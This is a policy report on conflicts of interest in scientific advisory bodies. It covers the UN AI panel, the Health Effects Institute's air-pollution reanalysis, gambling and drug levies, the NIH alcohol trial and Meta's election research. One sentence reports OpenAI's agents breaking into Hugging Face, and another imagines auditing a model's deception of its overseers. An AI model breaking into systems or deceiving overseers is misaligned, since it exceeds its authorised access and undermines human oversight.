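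The report also contains no declarations of members' individual interests. The UN's website shows that Nickel works for Meta, but not whether he owns Meta shares or whether a professor on the panel advises an AI company. Members serve in a personal capacity, which means that Meta cannot instruct Nickel on the panel's business. Meta still pays his salary, so serving in a personal capacity does not make members independent of their employers, although the press release implies that it does.

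Tucker and colleagues also criticise how the panel handles disagreement. Part of its job is to document where scientists disagree, yet the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell who disputed which points. The published text would look the same whether a company employee had persuaded the others to soften a warning or a safety researcher had persuaded them to strengthen one.

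Some of the bias may come from the evidence the panel uses. The report warns that AI developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on developers' test scores and similar evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Better declarations would not solve this problem, because a panel with no conflicts of interest would still have it. The panel would need to explain how much weight it gives to company results that nobody outside the company has checked.

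Critics disagree about which way the report might be biased. The Umeå researchers ask why it gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that they note matches the research interests of some prominent members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. This omission would suit AI companies. Neither criticism shows that a member's interests affected the text. Experts may emphasise catastrophe because they think the evidence supports it, and the definition largely follows earlier ones from the EU and the OECD.

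The Umeå group is also concerned that governments might filter the panel's findings, and the UN has a partial answer. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. In this respect the panel may be freer than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. However, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat and helped review the candidates, has its own policy aims. Tucker and colleagues therefore want a firewall between this office and the science, and want contributions pooled so that no government funds a particular piece of work.

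The critics disclose their interests at the end of their article. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and her laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. This short note gives more information about the interests of five authors than the panel's report gives about those of its 40 members.

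### The *Byline Times* investigation

On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper *Byline Times* published an investigation by its reporter Nafeez Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, which alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose technology the panel assesses. The charge was more damaging because the panel had presented a report on AI agents to the General Assembly days earlier. The report dealt with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as described in the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

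The allegation of close ties comes from the newspaper. The headline attributes only the word "conflicts" to the UN, which could cover very different admissions. The UN might mean only that some members have interests of the kind they must declare under the resolution, which would be routine. Or it might mean that particular ties should have kept someone away from a report, which would mean admitting that its safeguards had failed. In either case, the UN would not have conceded that the findings were wrong or that money had influenced them.

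The likely bias also depends on the donor's tie to an AI company. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic profits if the company does well, and might prefer experts who don't alarm its customers or regulators. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so some of its early supporters donated money and received no shares. Other donors may have supported both a company and outside researchers because they feared AI and wanted careful people to work on it, in which case their influence would more likely lead experts to exaggerate the risk. To judge the likely bias, a reader would need to know which panel members receive a donor's money, how much, and what the donor owns.

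Published declarations would have disclosed at least the first two facts before a journalist went looking for them. Either the members had declared these ties and the UN knew about them while the public did not, or they had not declared them and the UN's system missed them. In both cases, the panel is worse off than if it had published the declarations in July, when the Umeå researchers asked for them.

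### How other expert panels handle the same conflict

Suppose that, halfway through her term, a member of the UN panel accepts a $50,000 consultancy from a company whose product the panel is about to assess. She would have to declare the fee, but the resolution doesn't specify what should happen next.

Tucker and colleagues compare three other systems. At the IPCC, a standing committee would review her declaration in confidence and could act on it, but the public would have to trust its decision. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports, so her colleagues would know about the fee before they discussed the product. At the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, anyone could look up her declaration in a searchable database.

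Public declarations might lead a panel member to refuse a consultancy, even if nobody would read her declaration. In laboratory experiments, advisers often turned down conflicts of interest when they knew they would have to disclose them. But a member might also accept the consultancy and leave it off the form, and AI has no payment register that would expose the omission. Confidential review may encourage members to be more candid about a spouse's shares or a job they hope to get. A panel could publish members' own financial ties, let a committee see more private ones, and remind everyone of the relevant ties before each discussion.

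The scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act has a stricter rule. Under an EU regulation (2025), its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The member in the example should therefore lose her seat or refuse the fee, and Barral and Nickel could not join. The EU's *Rules of procedure* (2025) also requires the panel to adopt rules of procedure to put the regulation's principles into practice, and to review them at least every two years.

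The two panels' different duties may justify the EU's stricter rule. The EU's experts advise on which models pose a "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's (2025) call for members, and they can help the authorities that enforce the law. Their advice could cost a particular company money. The UN panel has no regulatory power and writes for every government, so a company has less to gain from any single sentence in its reports.

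The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, has a purpose closer to the UN panel's. Governments nominate representatives to advise its writers, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists them with their jobs. Most work for public bodies or universities, but Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony. India's representative, Balaraman Ravindran, also sits on the UN panel. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than if separate groups had written them.

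### Whether to exclude company staff

If the UN adopted the EU's rule, the panel would lose at least six of its 40 members. The rest would still have plenty of expertise in AI, but the panel would have fewer people who know from daily work how the largest companies build and test their models. An academic may not realise that a published test is out of date, or that a proposed safeguard would fail in practice. The rule would also make it harder to represent every region. Tadesse, for instance, is the only member from Ethiopia, and a country with few AI specialists may have none without company ties.

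This loss may be smaller than it looks, because confidentiality agreements probably stop Barral from telling the panel about unreleased Google models. She can correct mistakes and explain how such work is usually done, but she could also do that as a witness. The resolution allows the panel to consult outside experts informally, so it could question company scientists without letting them decide the report's conclusions. The panel would need to extend its disclosure rule, which now covers only candidates and members, to these scientists.

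A ban on company employees would also leave many other conflicts in place, such as those of a professor with a large company grant or the head of a nonprofit whose donors worry about catastrophe. A rule broad enough to exclude everyone with such conflicts might leave too few people to write the report. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers expert panels set up by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine the report of even a fully competent panel, and that there are no easy solutions.

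At a UN event on 21 September, a reporter asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone within the decade. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Google would probably benefit if the public were less afraid of AI, so a reader has reason to be wary when one of its executives gives this advice as a member of a UN panel. But her salary isn't needed to explain her opinion. Ressa, who doesn't work for an AI company, also criticised talk of killer robots at the event, and Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic harm from AI, called for a "global rational discussion".

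### What recusal and balanced teams can do

Recusal is less drastic than exclusion because a member stands aside only where the conflict applies. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including health, the economy, democracy and child safety. Nickel could work on the science of AI but not on the passages about child safety and democracy, since Meta runs some of the largest social networks. Barral and Nickel could both have stood aside from the section on the Hugging Face incident, because their employers compete with OpenAI and might gain from harsh findings. Someone other than the member concerned would have to decide when recusal applies. The co-chairs have interests of their own, so the standing committee that Tucker and colleagues propose would be a better choice.

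Recusal works poorly for the broadest conclusions. If the panel writes that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI, that conclusion affects every AI company and every nonprofit that raises money to prevent such harm. Every member with a stake in it, including Bengio, would have to recuse themselves, and the panel would lose much of its expertise on the subject.

A balanced author team is more practical for these conclusions. The panel could assign the passage to one member from a company, one who works on catastrophic risk, one who studies present harms, and two with no declared ties to AI companies or safety donors. Each would have a reason to challenge wording that favoured another's interests. Balance matters most in a small drafting group, where the six company employees could have much more influence than in a vote of all 40 members, in which they cannot outvote the other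 34.

A balanced team can still produce a misleading report if its members settle their differences by removing whatever anyone dislikes. Publishing disagreements, as the Umeå researchers request, would make this less likely. If the company scientist thinks a risk is half as large as the others do, the report could give both estimates, along with each side's reasons and declared interests. Governments could then see how much the conclusion depends on people who stand to gain from it.

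## Pooled research funding: the Health Effects Institute and Britain's gambling levy

The Umeå researchers wanted donors to the UN panel to pool their money so that no government could pay for a particular piece of work. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits their exhaust emissions, have funded air pollution research in this way since 1980, through the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The vehicle makers contribute voluntarily, whereas Britain has required gambling companies to pay for research, prevention and treatment since April 2025.

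### How the institute separates money from findings

From 1977, the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test how their emissions affect health. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms. *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, a set of slides by the Health Effects Institute on its own history, describes the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a source of evidence that both sides could trust, and the institute opened in 1980.

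The EPA normally provides half of the core budget and the companies provide the other half. Equal shares make it harder to accuse the institute of working for one side, but either side could still badly damage it by leaving. To limit the influence this gives them, the institute has an independent board, a Research Committee of outside scientists that chooses and oversees studies, and a separate Review Committee that evaluates the finished work. According to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, the Review Committee plays no part in choosing or overseeing studies, so its members have no earlier decision to defend when they criticise a study.

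The institute publishes the results of all its studies, along with the Review Committee's commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress an unwelcome finding. Its job under its charter, which the EPA quotes on a grant page, is to conduct and evaluate research and give the results to the public and government agencies. It makes no policy recommendations, so a car maker and a regulator can both fund its research on the health effects of pollution even if they disagree about how strict a limit should be.

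Sponsors still have some influence over what the institute studies, because they comment on its five-year research plan. Their conflicting interests offer some protection, but a question that neither the EPA nor the companies wanted to raise could go unstudied.

The institute was also slow in its early years. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the institute had started 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million and completed four.

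### Two studies of air pollution and death

The institute's best-known project was a check on other scientists' work. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. They linked the difference to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. In 1995, C. Arden Pope and colleagues reported a similar pattern among 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society had followed from 1982 to 1989. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted.

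In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies to set a new national limit on fine particles. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the dispute that followed. Some scientists suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise. Others pointed out that the pollution measurements covered only one to nine years, too short to show what people had breathed over a lifetime.

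Critics could not check any of this themselves, because Harvard and the American Cancer Society held the data. Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists demanded access, and some argued that data collected with federal money should be public. Opponents of release replied that participants had given personal information on a promise of confidentiality, and that the researchers had intellectual property rights in the data.

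In April 1997, a dean at Harvard's school of public health offered the institute the data and asked it to organise an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later did the same. According to the EPA, the agency, Congress and industry had also requested the reanalysis. Since all the main parties had asked for it before anyone knew the result, none could easily claim afterwards that an opponent had arranged it.

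### How the institute organised the reanalysis

The board first appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone affiliated with the original studies but did not automatically reject people who had expressed opinions on the proposed limit. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A larger advisory board commented on the plan and early progress. It included another published critic, an EPA scientist, an employee of the oil company Mobil and a representative of the car workers' union. These arrangements gave sceptics a chance to request the tests they thought most likely to expose a flaw, much as in an adversarial collaboration, although other people carried out the analysis.

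Thirteen teams applied. The panel identified the best qualified, then checked them for conflicts of interest, looking for people who had done research to support a position on the limit, worked closely with the original investigators, or helped write the EPA's main scientific document on particles. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998, everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. The original investigators kept ownership, and nobody could share the data without their written consent. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility and return or dispose of all copies at the end. In exchange, the team could analyse the complete records, and the institute would publish a full account of the methods and results. The original investigators explained their files and commented on the plan, but took no part in the reanalysis. They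 could publish a response alongside the final report but could not block the report's publication.

### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original data. It found a few errors, mostly in how the researchers had coded or included certain participants. In the Six Cities Study, correcting the follow-up records added 14 deaths. None of the errors changed the results much. The team calculated that the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities, while the original study had found 26%. For the American Cancer Society data, it got 18% instead of 17%. It could not audit the air measurements in the second study, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

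The team then tested whether other factors could explain the link between pollution and death. The link barely changed when the team added information that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as physical activity and marital status, and allowed for changes in people's smoking and weight over time.

Other tests weakened the link between fine particles and death rates. Pollution had fallen during the Six Cities Study, and when the team accounted for this, the link became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant. The team also found that nearby cities tended to have similar pollution and death rates. The original analysis had treated each city as separate evidence, which can make a link look stronger or more certain than it is. Correcting for this reduced the estimate.

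The most awkward finding for the EPA was that deaths were also linked with sulphur dioxide, another product of burning fuel, and that the link with fine particles shrank when the team included this gas in the analysis. If the gas caused some of the deaths, a limit on particles alone might prevent fewer deaths than the EPA expected. The team concluded that more than one component of polluted air might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, but thought the correction for nearby cities might have been too strong. They also warned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes death.

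Neither sponsor got everything it might have wanted. The numbers in the studies were sound, which did not help companies hoping to discredit them, but the EPA's case against fine particles in particular was less clear-cut than it had seemed. This is some evidence that the money did not determine the findings, though nobody can know what a team paid by only one side would have reported.

### Whether the opponents accepted it

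The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) calls the reanalysis a landmark and a model for the independent evaluation of science that affects policy, though this is the institute's judgement of its own work. The reanalysis did answer the suspicion that the original researchers had made serious mistakes. A critic who still suspected this would have had to explain why a team overseen partly by other critics had reproduced their results.

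The reanalysis did not end the political dispute. A US House committee included the report in its meeting documents in August 2013, 13 years after publication. The agreement that gave Krewski's team access also kept the raw data private, so the reanalysis could not satisfy people who wanted to run their own. Some opponents of the EPA's particle research objected to far more than the statistics. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes a 2012 lawsuit that Steve Milloy, a former coal executive, helped to bring. The suit compared the agency's experiments on volunteers who inhaled soot to Nazi medical experiments. Milloy is one vocal critic and may not represent the scientists who raised objections in the 1990s. But a reanalysis is unlikely to persuade people who oppose a regulation for reasons other than the data.

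### The institute's dependence on the EPA

The institute's main sponsors in 2025 were still the EPA and vehicle and engine makers such as Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, also supported it while it ran a research programme on pollution near oil and gas wells. The equal split between government and industry applies only to the core budget, so readers need to know who paid for a particular project to judge it. Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest donor, supports the institute's work outside the United States.

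The EPA awarded the institute $25 million in 2011, as reported in Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011). It awarded another $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The later grant averaged about $5 million a year, so the core budget would have been about $10 million a year if the companies matched it.

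That income now looks less secure. EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a critical report by a group that monitors US environmental agencies, says the Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54.4% for the 2026 fiscal year. E&E News reports that the agency is breaking up its Office of Research and Development, which has managed the partnership with the institute. Neither development means the grant has ended, and the institute planned new studies for 2026 and held registration for its annual conference in April as usual.

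If the EPA withdrew, companies would pay for almost all of the institute's core research, and it would become the kind of industry-funded body its founders wanted to avoid. It could restore the balance by finding another public partner, or by taking less money from the companies and shrinking its budget further.

### Why researchers distrusted gambling donations

British gambling companies used to have to contribute to research as a condition of their licences, but they chose how much to give and which organisations to support. Most of the money came from the four largest operators, and companies that gave little got most of the same benefits as those that gave more.

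Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research, education and treatment. It received about £47 million from companies in 2022/23 and spent about £9 million on research, according to the UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). The public research councils had awarded only about £3 million for gambling research since 2019. A small number of researchers produced most British gambling studies, and few could avoid money that came from the industry.

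GambleAware passed the companies' money to researchers, but critics objected that the charity still needed the companies to keep giving. A funder can also still shape research when its money goes through an intermediary, as happened with a US government trial of moderate drinking. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy*, 2025) that companies were comfortable with studies of what makes individuals vulnerable, but less so with research on addictive products or advertising. An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), similarly accuses betting companies of promoting "responsible gambling" to shift attention from their products to their customers.

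These critics are campaigners, and they describe a pattern without measuring it. Funders with no ties to gambling might also want to know why some people become addicted and others don't. But the criticism is plausible, because Coca-Cola's research money drew attention away from sugar in a similar way. The government acknowledged a perception that the industry had inappropriate influence, and said this perception had eroded trust.

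### What companies now pay, and who spends it

The compulsory levy replaced these donations in April 2025. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates, which apply to a company's gross gambling yield (the money customers stake minus the money they win).

| Type of business | Levy as a share of yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
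| Racecourse bookmakers, adult arcades and bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |

An online bookmaker that takes £1 billion in bets and pays out £900 million has a yield of £100 million, so it owes £1.1 million. Online companies pay more because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and because physical premises cost more to run. The National Lottery is exempt, but any other company that doesn't pay can lose its licence, as Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* explains.

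In the government's consultation, 24% of industry respondents supported the proposed method of charging, compared with 60% of public health bodies and treatment providers. Independent betting shops had asked to be treated differently from large companies, and the Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reports their anger when they weren't. Some campaigners wanted companies to pay in proportion to the harm they cause, but the government said it lacked the evidence to calculate this. New Zealand comes closer to charging for harm, because its rates depend partly on how many people seek help for problems with each type of gambling.

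The government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, but it raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, which awards grants after independent peer review. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, spends a small part on research it needs for its own work. For 2025/26, research received £22.1 million, about two and a half times what GambleAware had spent three years earlier.

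Ministers, unlike companies, have some say in which researchers get the money. The culture department sets the rates and the strategic direction, according to the Gambling Commission, and a board of officials monitors the spending. The same department is responsible for gambling policy, and LabourList's article accuses it of caring more about the health of gambling companies than that of their customers. The levy has replaced dependence on companies with dependence on a government that has interests of its own. This is probably an improvement, since Parliament and the press can question a minister about a grant programme more easily than a company about a donation. But it leaves the research budget open to political change, and the government plans to review by 2030 how it divides the money.

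### The first year of levy research

In June 2025, UKRI invited bids to run a £10 million research centre and made partnerships with organisations outside universities an "essential" requirement, listing "industry" as one kind of partner. This appalled campaigners who had spent years trying to get gambling companies out of research. UKRI answered that it had meant businesses in general and would allow contact with gambling companies only for a limited time and a specific purpose. By late August, it had revised the announcement seven times.

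It was harder to decide whether researchers who had taken GambleAware money should be eligible for levy funding. Some academics wanted to bar them for at least three years. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths in London, told Times Higher Education that a five-year delay was good practice in fields where profits had paid for research on harm. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, objected that a ban would exclude nearly every established scholar, because there had been so few other sources of funding. He acknowledged that he had an interest in the matter, saying the new system might make it harder for him to get funding. But the shortage of independent experts he described also makes strict exclusion difficult on a UN panel. UKRI chose to examine conflicts of interest case by case.

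The centre opened in 2026 under Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow, with partners at three other universities. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* also lists 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellowships. UKRI has since invited applications for further research (*Gambling harms research grants*). The levy has increased the amount of research, but it is too early to tell whether it has changed the findings. One way to check would be to compare the questions that levy-funded researchers study with those that GambleAware paid for, and see whether products and advertising get more attention.

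The prevention money caused a separate argument. According to LabourList's article, officials rejected newer, independent charities on vague grounds and approved older ones that had built up reserves from industry donations. If so, past donations still affected which charities survived, even though companies no longer chose the recipients. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the list of recipients had grown to 40 organisations by November 2026. Officials had just added seven, including Gambling with Lives, a small charity that educates young people about gambling.

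### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy has used compulsory payments to fund research for much longer. Drug companies there must pay a percentage of what they spend promoting their products, and in 2005 the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) began to use part of this money for independent studies. It approved 151 of them in its first three rounds, between 2005 and 2007, at a cost of about €78 million.

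AIFA's *Independent clinical research* lists comparisons between medicines and studies of rare diseases among its priorities. Both are sensible uses of a levy. Drug companies can pick weak rivals for their own trials, but a public fund can choose the comparison that doctors need. This corrects a bias in which questions get studied, which disclosure statements would not remove.

The scheme has survived for two decades. Companies originally paid 5% of their promotional spending, and AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution* shows that they had to pay 7% of their 2024 spending. In 2025, the agency offered €20 million for studies of drug-resistant infections and of treatments tailored to particular patients, after an earlier call for studies of rare diseases. But independent trials in Italy have declined sharply, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Clinical research Italy is fourth in the EU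 but few public resources*. The newspaper blames a chronic lack of funding, slow approvals, and a shortage of research nurses and data managers.

So a levy can last for 20 years without producing enough independent research. Only part of the Italian charge pays for studies, and companies pay nothing on staff costs, including their sales representatives' salaries. Trials also need hospitals with trained staff, and occasional grants for individual projects do little to build that capacity. Britain's decision to fund a permanent centre and fellowships may do more to build it, provided the money continues.

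### What a similar fund for AI would need

Companies need a reason to keep paying into a pooled fund when they dislike the results. Vehicle makers joined the Health Effects Institute voluntarily, but the law already required them to study their emissions, and their regulator was going to act on the evidence. An AI company without such a duty could leave after the fund's first embarrassing report. Donors to philanthropic pools for AI safety research can also stop giving. A levy would prevent companies from leaving, or from contributing little and relying on more generous competitors.

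A levy of only 0.1% on an AI company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million, roughly the Health Effects Institute's estimated core budget in the late 2010s. Revenue may be the wrong basis, though, because a company could develop a dangerous model before it sold much. Governments could instead charge companies for the computing power they use to train models, much as Italy charges drug companies for promotion. They would need to define that computing power strictly, or companies would relabel their spending. They would also need to protect the income from annual budget disputes, which have always affected the EPA's grant to the institute.

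A levy can fund research without giving researchers access to the evidence. The British levy does not require gambling companies to share their records with academics, and UKRI can only encourage them to do so. Without customers' betting histories, researchers may struggle to find out how an app's design affects the people who lose most. Under an AI levy without access rights, companies could likewise withhold their unreleased models, internal test results and incident records.

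The agreement behind the air pollution reanalysis offers a way to deal with this. Suppose an AI company reports that its new model almost never deceives its overseers, and critics doubt the result. A fund could choose an outside team by competition and let it examine the company's complete test records in a secure facility. The company would keep ownership of its data and could publish a reply, but could not block the report. Critics would help plan the analysis before anyone saw the results. Governments would probably have to require this kind of access by law, because Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to similar access only under heavy public pressure.

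A reanalysis of AI research would have to be much faster. The institute published its reanalysis more than three years after Harvard requested it, and in that time an AI company would have replaced its model several times. A fund could save time by signing access agreements and approving teams in advance, but it could still check only completed work. Krewski's team could recount deaths and test other explanations for them, but there are no such records for auditing a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2040.

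## Incomplete separation: the NIH alcohol trial and Meta's election studies

Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute pay into a budget, and outside scientists choose which studies it funds. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also put an intermediary between companies and researchers when it took alcohol companies' money for a trial of moderate drinking. But its staff and the lead scientist had discussed the trial with the companies for years beforehand. Meta let unpaid academics decide what to write about Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, but it kept control of the data. Both arrangements had real safeguards but still left the companies a way to influence the research.

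### A trial of one drink a day

People who drink moderately tend to have less heart disease than people who don't drink. The trial's protocol, Mukamal's *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2017), puts the difference in coronary heart disease at about 20%. But moderate drinkers may differ from abstainers in other ways that protect their hearts, and nobody had run a trial long enough to find out whether alcohol itself lowers the risk.

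Kenneth Mukamal, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, planned to recruit about 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease. Half would have one drink a day and half would abstain, for an average of six years. He would compare how soon people in each group died of any cause or had a heart attack, a stroke from a blocked artery, hospital treatment for chest pain or a procedure to reopen an artery.

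The whole project would take ten years and cost about $100 million. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the NIH institute that initiated the trial, planned to contribute $20 million. Five companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) pledged $67.7 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The companies' pledges made up 77% of the combined sum, but the protocol's title page names only the NIAAA as funder.

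Under the protocol's firewall, private funders would have no role in the design, the data or the articles, and their money would go to the NIH through a separate foundation. The protocol also bars any side study using the trial's participants from taking funding that might raise questions about conflicts of interest, a standard the trial itself would have failed.

### Four years of contact with the companies

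The *New York Times* revealed the companies' pledges in July 2017. Mukamal told the newspaper that his team had had "literally no contact with anyone in the alcohol industry" while planning the trial. In March 2018, the *Times* published evidence that he and NIAAA officials had courted the companies, and the NIH's director asked a working group to investigate.

The working group found that NIH officials had been in frequent contact with the alcohol industry since 2013 (Begley and Joseph, 2018, *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*). In 2014, scientists proposing the trial told alcohol executives that it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". This wording suggests that the scientists had already decided what the trial would find.

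The companies could also comment on the methods. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018), an article for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes emails, sent before the NIH had invited researchers to apply for the grant, in which Mukamal answered "methodological issues" raised by Diageo, Anheuser-Busch InBev and two industry bodies. Because the companies could question the plan before they decided whether to pay, anyone who wanted their money had a reason to propose a trial they would like. The emails do not establish that Mukamal changed the design to please the companies.

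NIH policy prohibited staff from soliciting donations from industry. One senior NIAAA official warned a colleague that presenting the trial to companies could count as solicitation, "which we absolutely cannot do". Several staff members hid what they were doing from others at the institute. The early discussions also gave Mukamal an advantage over rival applicants, and the working group concluded that they had "effectively steered funding" to him. The NIH normally relies on open competition to keep a funder's preferences out of the choice of researcher, so this safeguard failed too.

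### How the trial could have missed harms

The working group thought the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up, so it "could show benefits while missing harms". The harms included cancer, which takes years to develop and is far less common than heart disease in a group like this.

Suppose each group had 3,900 people, and 15% of the abstainers, or 585, developed a heart problem during the trial. If a daily drink reduced the risk by 20%, the drinkers would have 468 cases, and a difference of 117 is too large to attribute to chance. Now suppose 2% of the abstainers developed a cancer that a daily drink makes 10% more common, which is roughly the protocol's estimate for breast cancer. There would be 78 cases among the abstainers and 86 among the drinkers, and chance could easily explain the extra eight. Researchers could analyse these results honestly and still report a clear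 benefit and no clear harm.

Mukamal had respectable reasons for this design. A trial of people at high risk of heart disease needs fewer participants, because more of them fall ill. But according to the protocol, these people would also have the most to gain from alcohol if it protected the heart. Deaths from cancer would have counted in the main result, but a larger fall in deaths from heart disease could have hidden a rise in them.

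Scientists with no contact with the alcohol industry could have produced a design with these weaknesses, but the working group concluded that the contacts between Mukamal, the officials and the industry appeared to have intentionally biased the trial's premise towards finding a benefit.

### The end of the trial

The trial began enrolling participants in February 2018. It had enrolled 105 by 10 May, when the NIH suspended it, according to The Hospitalist. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew in June because it thought the controversy threatened the study's credibility (KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study*). A week later, an advisory committee voted unanimously to end the trial, and the NIH agreed. The NIAAA and the companies had spent $15.8 million. The trial produced no results, so nobody can know whether its findings would have been biased.

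Public Citizen objected that the NIH had investigated itself, since its director had chosen the working group and made his own deputy its chair. This is a good reason to doubt that the inquiry would have exposed failures by the NIH's leaders, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings about the NIAAA, because those findings embarrassed the whole NIH.

In June 2017, Mukamal signed the protocol, which promised that private funders would have no role. The companies could have stayed out from then on and still had the trial they had been offered, led by the scientist who had answered their questions. To protect the design, the NIH would have needed a firewall before anyone asked for money. Companies could have paid into a general fund for alcohol research, and the NIH could then have chosen the question and the researchers in an open competition. The companies might have refused, since their money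 could have gone to a study of alcohol and cancer.

A Spanish team is now studying moderate drinking with public money from the European Research Council, so the alcohol industry has no sponsor's influence over the design. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes the team's plan to assign more than 10,000 regular drinkers either to stop or to drink moderately for four years. But that is even shorter than the follow-up planned for the American trial, so this trial may also be too short to detect slow-growing cancers.

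### What Meta's academic partners controlled

In 2020, Meta (then Facebook) invited academics to study how its platforms affected that year's presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the project, which eventually had 17 outside academics. The founders of Social Science One, an earlier project that gave academics Facebook data, had recommended Stroud and Tucker, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise the choice of team because its members had to have worked with Social Science One. However, some members were longstanding critics of Meta.

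Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it. They controlled the research design, within limits set by Meta, and had the final say on the analysis and the text. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that nobody could quietly change them to suit the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

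Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for three years and explained its limits in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could block work that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal obligations. The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, when normally they would have analysed the data on their own computers. The Annenberg School describes this as "no-strings-attached access", a description that is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account.

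### What the studies found

The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that Meta's algorithms strongly affected what people saw, and that users on the left and right tended to see different political news. But changing people's feeds for about three months did not measurably change their political attitudes. In one experiment, removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge but did not reduce polarisation. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reported that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

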